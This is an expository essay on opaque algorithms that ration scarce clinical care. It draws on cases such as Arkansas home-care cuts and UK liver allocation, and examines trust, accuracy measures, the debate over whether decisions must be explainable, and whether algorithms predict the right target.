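# Trusting and checking opaque algorithms that allocate scarce clinical care

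## How algorithms share out scarce care, and why they are hard to see into

An allocation algorithm is a calculation that scores, ranks or selects patients for a resource too scarce for everyone who could use it. The resource might be a donor liver, an intensive care bed, a place on a support programme or an hour of help at home. Some of these algorithms are simple enough to work out on paper. Others are machine-learning models, which derive their formulas from the records of past patients. Transplant services, hospitals, insurers and governments use them because they have to choose between patients, often quickly, and apply the same standard to thousands of people.

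Tammy Dobbs, who lives in Arkansas, has cerebral palsy. She cannot use her hands and needs help getting into her wheelchair. For years a state programme gave her an aide for eight hours a day. In 2016 an assessor entered her answers to a long questionnaire into a laptop and told her that she would now get about four hours. When Dobbs protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021).

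Dobbs's condition had not improved, but the state had changed its method. An assessor now asked each person 286 questions, software sorted people into levels of need, and each level carried a standard number of hours. The algorithm's role in the cuts became clear only when Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, began to examine the program. His organisation sued. According to The Markup (2020), the lawsuit revealed that the vendor installing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor admitted the mistake over cerebral palsy, but the tool's designer disputes that leaving out diabetes was an error. Dobbs had one of the two conditions, and neither she nor the assessor could have learned of the problem from the laptop.

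### From data to allocation

Suppose a hospital discharges two hundred patients a month but can send a nurse to visit only thirty of them at home. Staff enter each patient's age, diagnosis, recent admissions and blood results into a model as its inputs. The developers have trained the model to predict one outcome, the prediction target, which here might be an emergency return to hospital within thirty days. The model produces a score for each patient, such as a 22% risk. The hospital then needs a rule that turns scores into visits. It can rank the patients and take the top thirty, or it can offer a visit to everyone above a cut-off and aim to select about thirty. The nurse in charge then accepts the list or departs from it. A departure is an override if she has the authority to make it and records it.

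Cut-offs deserve some suspicion because they turn small differences into large ones. In Arkansas, a single point, such as one for a fever in the last three days, could greatly change a person's hours of care for the whole year.

Someone must decide how a risk score will be used, because the model does not determine this. The same 22% risk could support a home visit, a longer hospital stay, or a refusal of elective surgery because the patient will probably do badly. In Arkansas, the algorithm set only the proportions between levels of care, and the state decided how many hours each level received.

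Nor do the patients at highest risk always gain the most from help. Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, writes the allocation problem out formally:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ · E[u(i, j)], subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here πᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i gets resource j and 0 if not, Cⱼ is the number of units of that resource, and E[u(i, j)] is patient i's expected health gain from getting the resource rather than going without. An ordinary risk model estimates how badly a patient will do, usually under whatever care past patients happened to get, and not how much the patient would gain from the resource.

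To show that the difference matters, Ferzana simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds, and held the accuracy of the predictions constant. One rule gave resources to patients above a fixed risk threshold until none were left. A second rule gave them to the patients with the largest expected gain, weighted by severity, and produced 18 to 25% more total benefit. These percentages deserve little weight, because the patients were invented and Ferzana judged both rules largely by the quantity that the second rule sets out to maximise. Even so, two hospitals could buy the same model, with the same accuracy, and do different amounts of good with it depending on how they allocate care.

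Acting on a prediction can change the outcome, as Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*. A patient whom a model marks as likely to collapse gets closer attention and so may not collapse, which makes the model look wrong in the records.

### Where these algorithms are at work

Transplant services rank waiting lists when an organ becomes available. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how the UK uses a score to rank the national list for each liver. When intensive care beds run short, a triage team may use a severity score to help decide who gets the next one. Emergency departments sort arrivals by urgency, and software can suggest the urgency level from vital signs and the patient's complaint.

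Deterioration alerts help direct scarce staff attention among patients already in hospital. One intensive care system that Starke and colleagues discuss warns of circulatory failure eight hours ahead. Health systems use risk scores to pick patients for extra care programmes, and one widely used American product relied on predicted cost as a proxy for need. Insurers use algorithms to limit what they pay for. On the American radio programme Marketplace, the reporter Casey Ross described insurers that ended coverage for older patients in care facilities in line with a predicted length of stay.

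Some of these uses prioritise, which means setting the order in which everyone is served, while others ration, which means some people go without. An emergency department prioritises, since everyone who waits will see a doctor. A liver transplant list rations whenever there are fewer livers than patients who need one, even though the ranking looks much the same on a screen. Prioritising can become rationing when treatment has to happen within a certain time, because a patient far enough down the queue may in effect go without. A hospital that thinks it is only prioritising should therefore check how long the people at the bottom wait.

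Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the Arkansas tool, told The Guardian that it divides the available care as equitably as possible and does not calculate how many hours people need. "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct," he said. That is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it also means that even a perfect formula would have left people short of care, and that some complaints about allocation algorithms are really complaints about budgets.

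### Three sources of opacity

An algorithm is opaque to a person who cannot see or follow how it reached its output, so opacity depends on who is looking. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) points out that patients who do not understand a system may be able to rely on professionals who do. Dobbs could not, because the professional in the room was reading from the same screen.

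Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale and character of machine learning. Writers on medical AI have kept this distinction, which is useful because each source needs a different remedy.

Commercial secrecy makes some algorithms hard to see into. The owner of a proprietary system keeps the model, its data or its test results secret. The ACLU of New Jersey, a civil liberties group, complains that the organisations behind care-rationing algorithms do not share how the algorithms work. Public bodies can be secretive too. Idaho built its own formula for home care budgets, and when people asked why their budgets had fallen, the state called the formula a trade secret. A lawsuit eventually forced disclosure and revealed that the state had built the formula on badly flawed data.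 Because the information already exists, the remedy is to require its disclosure through a contract, a law or a court order.

Even if a hospital obtained every parameter of a large model (the numbers set by training), the model could still be too complex to understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) divides the opacity that comes from this complexity into two kinds. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to those parameters. Inference opacity means that they cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, such as why a patient ranked fortieth.

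*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (2023) holds that regulation and education can reduce secrecy and illiteracy, but that complexity is inherent to machine learning. That seems a little too pessimistic. A buyer can often choose a simpler model. Narayanan and colleagues also argue that people can understand how a system behaves without understanding its insides, by changing an input and seeing what happens to the score. A patient cares mostly about her own case, and she may learn more about it from a public calculator than from the source code. So the remedies for complexity are simpler models and thorough testing of behaviour.

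Some rules are open to inspection, but the people they govern still can't understand them. Arkansas's algorithm fits on about twenty printed pages and has neither hidden layers nor millions of parameters, yet it is very hard to decipher without expert help. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, a label that blames the reader, sometimes unfairly.

Nebraska shows how simple such a rule can look. In 2025 the state brought in a disability assessment from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas tool. The answers produce an index, and the index sets a funding tier: from 0.76 to 1.23 is intermediate. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* (2026) tells of Will Safranek, whose index came out at 1.23, a hundredth below the high tier. His father listed 49 issues and errors in the assessment. The department changed several answers, and the index did not move. Anyone can compare 1.23 with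 a cut-off, but the family still could not see which answers counted or how much. (The new tool was not bad for everyone. About a quarter of those already in the programme moved up a tier, while almost 600 people lost funding.)

For years, American doctors estimated kidney function with a short formula that made the kidneys look healthier if the patient was marked as Black. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants. Doctors could look up the formula, but a patient would first have had to know it existed.

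People in this position need an explanation of why the algorithm gave a particular output, in terms they can understand. Publishing more technical detail will not help them. After the federal court ruled against Arkansas, the state began giving people lists of the assessment items that had changed from one year to the next, which is a modest version of such an explanation. Officials may need explanations too. A researcher who studied the redesign of the US kidney allocation system told Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, that policymakers lack the expertise and confidence to ask key questions about algorithms.

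A system can be secret, complex and poorly understood all at once, and then the order in which these problems are fixed matters. The model has to be disclosed early to someone competent, because nobody outside can check a plain-language leaflet about a secret model.

### Relying on a tool, trusting an institution

People often ask whether they can trust an algorithm. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reviews the debate over what that is. Annette Baier thought that people who trust someone also expect that person to act out of goodwill towards them, so the person can betray them rather than just disappoint them as a broken alarm clock would. Critics reply that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Some theories instead treat trust as only a judgement that the risk is low, which removes the distinction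 between trust and reliance.

Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, report two views on whether an algorithm can be trusted at all. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley says that people can rely on an algorithm but cannot trust it, because it holds no commitments. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues allow a less demanding notion of trust, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable. Hospitals should be slow to give that kind of trust. Other philosophers defend the idea of trustworthy AI outright. *Trustworthy AI* (2024) addresses an objection to their account from a critic named Song, who argues that it would imply that AI systems can betray us, which sounds wrong.

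A hospital doesn't have to settle this, because on all of these views the people behind the algorithm can make promises and be held accountable for breaking them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. In Arkansas, those people were the designer of the rule, the vendor who coded it and the officials who set the hours.

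We can distinguish reliance from trust. Reliance means acting on an algorithm's output, and it is justified when the evidence supports that use. People trust a person or institution when they are willing to depend on someone they expect to act competently and answer for the result.

Starke and colleagues argue that trust in an institution that allocates care should rest on its competence, reliability and openness about the value choices in the algorithm's design, and on its using the algorithm to improve patients' health rather than to raise an insurer's profits. They think the goodwill a patient hopes for from her own doctor is a poor standard here, because the decision comes from a health system with many actors. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, argue that enforceable rules and clear liability should come first, and that trust may follow. They say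 that asking the public to trust technology companies means asking people to make themselves vulnerable without good reason. This seems sound advice about a supplier with no record, though somebody still has to trust the regulator who enforces the rules.

A doctor who confuses the two attitudes may accept a model's output for a particular patient because a regulator has cleared the product, a good hospital has bought it, and the published results are strong. Hanhart and Zohar call this unnoticed shift the characteristic error of algorithmic diagnosis. Doctors also rely on colleagues whose reasoning they cannot see, but a colleague can answer questions and take responsibility. A colleague's mistakes also tend to be her own, whereas a model's mistakes affect whole groups of patients wherever it is used.

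Their argument concerns diagnosis and applies only partly to allocation. A transplant board choosing a ranking rule for a whole country is deciding for a population, so population results are the right evidence. But a doctor who thinks the rule has misjudged one patient needs more than those results.

### Assurance and four measures of accuracy

Assurance is evidence and independent checking that give grounds for relying on a system for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so evidence that a score puts an emergency queue in a sensible order gives no assurance for using the same score to refuse intensive care.

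Much of the evidence is reported using four measures. In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the number of selected patients who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number of selected patients who do not, and FN (false negatives) is the number of patients who have the outcome but whom the algorithm did not select. S₁ is the score of a randomly chosen patient with the outcome, and S₀ is the score of a randomly chosen patient without it.

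| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of patients who have the outcome whom the algorithm selects | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Positive predictive value | The share of selected patients who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) |
| AUC (area under the curve, also AUROC) | The probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it | P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀) |
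| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs | Perfect if, for every r, the outcome occurs in a share r of the patients given risk r |

Sensitivity and positive predictive value depend on the hospital's cutoff for selecting patients, and when care is scarce, the number of places determines that cutoff. If a hospital has k places and n patients will have the outcome, with n larger than k, even a perfect model cannot have a sensitivity above k/n, so a low figure may reflect the shortage. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is, so a figure from one hospital may not hold at another.

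An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every patient with the outcome scores above every patient without it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged while making a well-calibrated model badly wrong. It also averages over the whole list, while the patients competing for a bed are those near the cut-off. Calibration matters most when people use the predicted risk itself, for instance by comparing it with a fixed threshold. A model can be well calibrated overall but not for one group. Hanhart and Zohar warn that a model can report a probability of 0.94 and be systematically wrong for a subpopulation.

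All four measures compare the model's predictions with its prediction target, so a model that predicts cost can do well on all four and still identify sick patients poorly.

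## Deciding when an explanation is required

Even if a model does well on all four measures, a patient it ranks too low to get a bed can still ask why. If the hospital must be able to explain every score, it may have to give up some of the most complex models, and perhaps some accuracy.

### The case for accuracy

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care whether an algorithm works and should not insist on knowing how. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, and Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, set out his argument in order to disagree with it. It goes roughly like this:

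1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, and this is acceptable if the treatments have proved effective.
2. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, a test of whether something works is better evidence than a theory of why it should.
3. Choosing a less accurate model over a more accurate one puts patients at risk.
4. An explanation of a model would reveal which patterns in the data it uses, and those patterns need not be causes of anything.
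5. So medicine should demand proof of accuracy for a specific task, and should not demand explanations across the board.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. London cites radical mastectomy as a case where theory misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred it because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer coming back, but clinical trials refuted this. He writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" if it means choosing less accurate models without assurance of some offsetting benefit.

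Most of London's argument is hard to dispute for a diagnostic tool. It is also stricter than it sounds, because he wants developers to name the exact use of a system, test it on varied data and compare it with standard care in trials. His argument therefore does not justify a hospital's use of an untested model.

London discusses an awkward case for his view, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that allocated intensive care beds by this score might have turned away patients who were surviving because of that care. London replies that the model was right about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That's true, but somebody has to notice the mistake,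 and a doctor is more likely to do so if she can read the model's weights.

### Reliability as a ground for belief

London's argument needs an account of what makes it reasonable to believe an output that nobody can explain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer one under the name computational reliabilism. (A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow.) Suppose a system calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, medical staff may believe that a given dose is right because the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They state the idea as a comparison of probabilities:

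P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that was right before by luck)

The inequality explains why a good record gives some reason to trust a process, but it is easy to satisfy. Being right 51% of the time is enough if the alternative is right half the time. Someone deciding who gets a liver needs to know how reliable the process is, and for which patients.

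Durán and Jongsma adopt four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation, which means checking the calculations against known solutions and the results against experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- The judgement of experts, on whom medicine depends heavily.

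They add transparency as a further sign, but deny that it can settle the matter alone. To make a black box transparent, a developer typically builds a second algorithm that displays the variables at work in the first. The user then has to believe that the second algorithm describes the first correctly, and she can't see into it either. This is a good objection to explanations produced by a second algorithm, but a much weaker one to a model simple enough to read directly.

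In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that their list of signs is open to additions and has no fixed ranking. This makes the account flexible but hard for a supplier to fail, since almost any supplier can point to at least one sign. A buyer would have to decide in advance which signs are required.

They also distinguish believing an output from acting on it. An algorithm may correctly detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. The gap is even wider in allocation, because a reliable prediction of survival doesn't settle whether survival should decide who gets the bed.

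Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept part of this argument in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. But they doubt that prediction and value judgement separate cleanly, because a treatment recommendation may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If the model is opaque, the doctor and patient have little chance of finding that judgement and disagreeing with it. They also worry that people trust automated advice too readily, and wonder whether transparency would offer some protection.

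The most useful objection from Véliz and colleagues is that an algorithm can become unreliable as circumstances change. They imagine one that rightly treats a patient's postcode as a sign of severe cancer because a toxic factory stands nearby. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may then overdiagnose severe disease there, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal this overtreatment. That may be too strong, but overtreatment is hard to detect because nobody sees what a removed tumour would have done. Allocation has a similar problem, because nobody learns how a patient who went without an organ would have fared with it.

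This also weakens the comparison with aspirin. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. People also chose how an algorithm works and could have chosen differently.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, prefers to compare opaque AI with human specialists. Most people cannot follow an engineer's reasons for thinking a power plant is safe, but they can still responsibly defer to her. Ross concludes that opaque AI may be acceptable if people can establish its trustworthiness in another way. The comparison is good but limited, because other engineers can follow the engineer's reasoning and catch her mistakes, while no group of experts can check a sufficiently complex model's reasoning in this way.

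### Why allocation differs from treatment

A patient can refuse lithium, and prescribing it to her takes nothing from other patients. An allocation algorithm gives one person a resource that someone else then cannot have. Because of this difference, Rueda and colleagues think that a person who is denied a life-saving resource, and may die as a result, can reasonably ask on what basis the service chose.

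They distinguish two ways of judging whether a distribution is just. Outcome-oriented justice looks at results, such as the number of lives saved or the years of life gained, sometimes with a weighting for quality of life. On this view accuracy matters most, since a badly matched liver wastes years of life that someone could have had. Procedural justice looks at how the decision came about. A fair procedure uses relevant considerations and leaves someone answerable for the choice, and Rueda and colleagues argue that people cannot check either without an explanation. (Accountability for reasonableness, Norman Daniels's standard for setting health priorities, is a procedural view.)

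Older people and poorer people often have other illnesses, so they tend to gain less from a scarce treatment. A service that predicts benefit more accurately and always chooses the patients it expects to benefit most will therefore turn them away more consistently. People will disagree about whether this is right, and no measure of accuracy can settle that disagreement.

Rueda and colleagues want developers to pursue both kinds of justice. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a "comprehensive outcome", which includes the process that led to a result as well as the result itself. If the right patient gets a liver for reasons nobody can state, the comprehensive outcome is worse than if the same patient gets it for reasons anyone can examine.

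Rueda and colleagues' main example is the liver transplant list. For two decades most countries have ranked patients by their risk of dying while they wait, using a score called MELD that is based on only three blood measurements. The UK's newer score is designed to send each liver to the person in whom it will last longest, and uses 28 variables, 21 about the recipient and 7 about the donor. The extra variables make the score harder to explain, though Rueda and colleagues say people can still work out how much weight each one carries. Researchers have since built neural networks (models made of many layers of simple connected calculations) to match donors with recipients. These detect more complicated relationships and predict more accurately than linear models, but nobody can tell how much each variable counted.

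An opaque algorithm may rank patients using characteristics that should be irrelevant. Even if a developer removes ethnicity, occupation and home address from the data, a combination of clinical variables may still stand in for them. Rueda and colleagues treat this as a drawback of opacity, but the example only partly supports them. A service can test a black box for unequal results by comparing its outputs across groups of patients. A formula with readable weights can also treat a group badly, which is why Narayanan and colleagues asked whether the UK score excludes younger patients. An explanation helps more with what group statistics leave out, such as why one patient ranked below another and who is responsible for that ranking.

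Rueda and colleagues do not call for a ban. They make five recommendations for anyone considering an unexplainable algorithm:

1. Monitor what the public thinks, since a backlash could damage support for the whole service.
2. Judge each use by its context and by how many people will go without.
3. Treat the algorithm's prediction as advice, and leave the decision to people and institutions.
4. Give patients who want it an account of why the institution adopted the algorithm, what ethical considerations went into its design and training, and which criteria guide the distribution.
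5. Compare the algorithm with the alternatives, counting its financial and environmental costs and also the cost of not using it.

The duty to give an institutional account is probably the most valuable of these. It is also hard to reconcile with their claim that procedural fairness requires explainability, because a hospital could meet much of the duty even if the model remained opaque.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, also supports separating prediction from decision. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The separation has to hold in practice, though. If a committee has never departed from the algorithm's ranking, the algorithm is making the decisions, even if the policy assigns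 them to the committee.

### Is opacity easier to accept when everyone is served?

Rueda and colleagues say that an opaque algorithm is less of a problem when it only prioritises patients. If every candidate eventually gets an intensive care bed, they reason, it matters less that nobody can explain the order. They say the same about cases where three livers are available for three or fewer compatible candidates, because every candidate gets one.

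Patients who would "eventually" get a bed can die while they wait. Suppose ten patients need intensive care and two beds become free each day, starting today. The last two patients wait four days. If each day of waiting carries a 5% risk of death, their risk of dying before they reach a bed is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, while the first two face no such risk. These figures are invented, but wherever delay is dangerous, the order of treatment affects who survives to get a bed. With the three livers, the problem is quality. Donor organs vary, so someone gets the worst one and may want to know why.

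Rationing does not always call for a detailed explanation. A health system that offers monthly phone calls to only some patients is rationing, but those who miss out may lose very little.

The distinction is a rough guide to what matters, which is how much worse off the last person is than the first, and whether anyone can correct that later. Because scarcity changes from week to week and a transplant service can't switch from a black box to a readable model whenever livers run short, it should choose the model that suits the weeks when they are scarce.

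### Reasons to think a decision correct

A patient or doctor may want a justification of a model's judgement, meaning reasons to think it is a good one, rather than an explanation of how the model arrived at it. Hatherley and colleagues complain that research on explainable AI has neglected justification.

Some philosophers now argue that services should ask for algorithmic justifiability instead of transparency. A system is justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct. Models often work through proxies, measurable stand-ins for what matters, and knowing the proxy isn't enough to judge whether the decision was right. For example, an American product used predicted cost to choose patients for extra care. A doctor could know exactly how it calculated cost and still not know whether cost was a fair guide to need.

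A justifiable system might have two parts. One model recommends a patient for a scarce bed, and a second writes an argument for the recommendation from medical evidence and the principles that should govern the choice. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. A doctor checks the argument. If the recommendation is wrong, the argument must contain a false statement or a bad inference, and she has some chance of finding it.

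Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, give a reason for wanting to see how a model works as well. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into it, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind. With an opaque model, she could only have deferred to the recommendation or refused it. They say this gives hospitals a reason to prefer transparent models, but greater accuracy or efficiency could outweigh it.

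When care is being allocated, a justification that doesn't depend on how the algorithm reached its decision has a serious weakness, because it can hide unfair differences between patients. Suppose a model is used to refuse intensive care to patients from one neighbourhood when their frailty score exceeds 5, and to everyone else when it exceeds 6. Either threshold might be defensible, so each refusal can be justified on its own, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares many refusals. Defenders of justifiability accept this and call for regular audits of the reasons given.

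Audits would help with the pattern but not with an individual appeal. If a service tells a woman that it refused her because of her kidney function, and she proves that the kidney result was wrong, the decision ought to be open to change. But if kidney function played no part in her score, correcting the result will not change the score. Something similar happened to Will Safranek's family in Nebraska, where officials corrected several of his answers but his index did not change. A service that explains a refusal should therefore give reasons that the refusal depended on.

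### Why an explanation may misdescribe the model

Many products promise to explain a black box after the event. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned about such post hoc explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). The usual method starts with the black box, f, and its score for a patient, x. The developer feeds in many slightly altered versions of that patient and records the scores. A second algorithm then looks for a simple function, g, that reproduces those scores as closely as it can:

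choose g to minimise Σ w(x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

Each x′ is an altered version of the real patient, and w(x′) gives more weight to the versions that most resemble that patient. The user reads the explanation from g, a second algorithm that learns from the black box's outputs, not from patient outcomes. A close match between g and the black box is therefore no evidence that the score was medically right.

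A simple model g that explains a black box cannot fit it perfectly, since a perfect copy would make the black box unnecessary. Suppose a black box gives ten priority points to patients who have both liver failure and kidney failure, and none to anyone else. If a patient has both conditions, removing either one takes away all ten points, so a g fitted near that patient may assign ten points to each condition. That explanation fits this patient's case, but it would mislead a patient with neither condition, who would expect ten points after developing kidney failure and get none.

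Babic and colleagues say such accounts give users "ersatz understanding". They add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that investigators tracing a mistake may examine the approximation instead of the model. Hatherley and colleagues, who cite similar criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues, think these explanations also leave out too much. For example, software may highlight the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk result, but a doctor who disagrees with the result learns little about why she should accept it.

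In reply, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximations can still improve users' working knowledge of a model, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The argument is plausible for a developer looking for faults or a doctor who wants a hint about where to look, though only experiments can show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. It is much less plausible for a refusal letter, because a patient who reads that her age counted against her will take that as the reason, even though it may describe only the approximation.

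### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

The alternative is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a points score or a short decision tree. Its explanation comes from the same function that produced the ranking.

Babic and colleagues are sceptical about requiring explanations in most of medicine. They compare medical AI to approved drugs, which doctors prescribe because regulators and other experts have checked them. But they make an exception for scarce resources. If a system used predicted kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, they would prefer a model that was interpretable from the outset, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Critics and defenders of explainability therefore hold similar views on allocation.

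Hatherley and colleagues argue that giving up some accuracy for an explanation may harm patients less than it seems to, because an accurate prediction helps them only if people use it well. Users who find an algorithm opaque are more likely to reject its advice, even when following it would give better results. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. This argument applies better to a triage tool on a ward, which a doctor can ignore, than to a national organ list, where the ranking may take effect whatever an individual doctor thinks of it.

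The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability usually conflict. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that simpler models can perform about as well as deep neural networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful items, as medical data often do. Developers can also correct the data and improve the next version more easily when they understand the model. Babic and colleagues accept that complex models may offer little advantage on structured patient records, but they think simpler models would probably be less accurate in image recognition and genetics. Many allocation algorithms use ages, diagnoses and blood results, so Rudin's claim applies to much of the field.

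A simple model may not always match a complex one. The studies of liver matching that Rueda and colleagues cite found neural networks more accurate than linear models. Rudin's rule is that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without showing that no interpretable model can do as well. Taken literally, that requires proving that no such model exists. A more modest request is for the supplier to build the best interpretable model it can and compare it with the black box on the same patients. If the black box has an AUC of 0.82 and the interpretable model 0.81, the buyer should also ask how many patients near the cut-off would change places, and which ranking served them better.

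### What members of the public prefer

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Laypeople liked interpretable AI across many applications, regardless of how accurate it was or how much it decided on its own. They rated interpretability as more important when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they tended to choose accuracy, and according to Rueda and colleagues they did so even for scarce medical treatments.

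These findings are compatible. People can think explanations matter most when a treatment is scarce and still think getting the treatment to the right person matters more than explaining the decision.

For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, and voted on which they preferred in two healthcare scenarios and two from other fields. They favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in the other fields they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. Rueda and colleagues report that most jurors accepted less explainability for greater accuracy in the kidney transplantation scenario, one of the two in healthcare, but put explainability first in criminal justice.

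Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but they discussed the question for five days, which makes their votes more informative than a quick poll. The results are evidence against the claim that the public will never accept an opaque transplant algorithm. They don't show that patients would accept a decision without reasons, because the jurors were choosing a system and had not just been passed over for a kidney. A person could reasonably vote for the more accurate system and still expect an explanation if it later ranked her last.

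### A working test

It is more useful to ask a supplier specific questions about who needs a reason, what they need it for, and whether the rule, the patient's data or the model's mechanism would supply it than to ask whether the algorithm is explainable, which is too vague. The rule means the system's aim, the criteria it may use and how scores determine who gets a place. People may need a reason even if the law does not entitle them to one.

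| Who needs a reason | For what purpose | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who went without | To find a mistake in her record | Her data, as the algorithm received them, and whether correcting them changes the result |
| A patient or member of the public | To dispute the priorities | The rule, with the institution's grounds for adopting it |
| A doctor considering an override | To judge whether the score suits this patient | The patient's data, and a list of what the model leaves out |
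| An investigator | To find out why a group scores badly or what caused an error | The mechanism, or tests that change one input at a time |

A service can use an opaque model if it has good evidence that the model is accurate for that purpose, and if the rule and the data are enough to explain the decision to everyone with a serious claim to a reason. If some people need to know how the model works, and tests of its behaviour would not be enough, the service should use an interpretable model or leave the decision to people who can give their reasons.

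Tammy Dobbs could have learned from the state's rule how many hours went with each level of need, and she could have checked her data to see whether the assessor had recorded her answers correctly. Neither would have uncovered the software's faulty handling of cerebral palsy. For that, someone acting for her had to be able to examine the program, though she did not have to understand it herself.

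## Checking what the algorithm is built to achieve

In Arkansas, an expert who examined the program could find a fault because the software mishandled cerebral palsy in a way the vendor had not intended. A program can also work exactly as its developers intended and still send care to the wrong patients, because they trained it to predict the wrong outcome. Accuracy tests cannot find that fault because they measure only how well the program predicts the outcome its developers chose.

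A buyer can check a model's target by asking who would get the resource if the model predicted that target perfectly for every patient, and whether the hospital would be willing to defend that list. If it would not, predicting the target more accurately will not help and may do harm, because some of a less accurate model's errors give the resource to patients who should get it. This check takes the developer's documentation and an afternoon's discussion, while a test on local patients can take months, so it makes sense to do the check first.

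Narayanan and colleagues use "construct" to mean what a service really wants to know, and "target-construct mismatch" to mean the gap between the construct and what the model predicts. In their experience, something almost always stops developers from measuring the construct accurately. The UK's liver score is worth examining in detail because its developers meant well, simulated the rule before using it and took comments from patients, but still ended up with a mismatch.

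### Need, utility and benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, considered three aims for its liver scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains them in a guide for patients. Allocation by need gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. Allocation by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest with it. Allocation by benefit gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

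Let W be how long a patient would live without a transplant, and T how long the same patient would live with this particular liver. Need picks the smallest W, utility picks the largest T, and benefit picks the largest T − W. Three invented patients show how far apart these can be:

| Patient | Years without a transplant (W) | Years with one (T) | Years gained (T − W) | Years gained within the first five |
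|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 21 | 17 | 1 |

A ranks first by need, C by utility and B by benefit. The UK's score counts only the first five years, as the last column does, and there A ranks first.

Most national schemes allocate livers by need, according to the British Liver Trust. Need is easy for people to understand, and doctors can predict which patients are most likely to die without a transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most life from each liver, but it leaves the sickest patients waiting, and doctors find survival after a transplant hard to predict. Benefit is a compromise between the two, and the Trust calls it the hardest aim to measure. One reason is that benefit is the difference between predicted survival with a transplant and without one. If the errors in the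 two predictions are independent, their variances add up, so the difference is less certain than either prediction.

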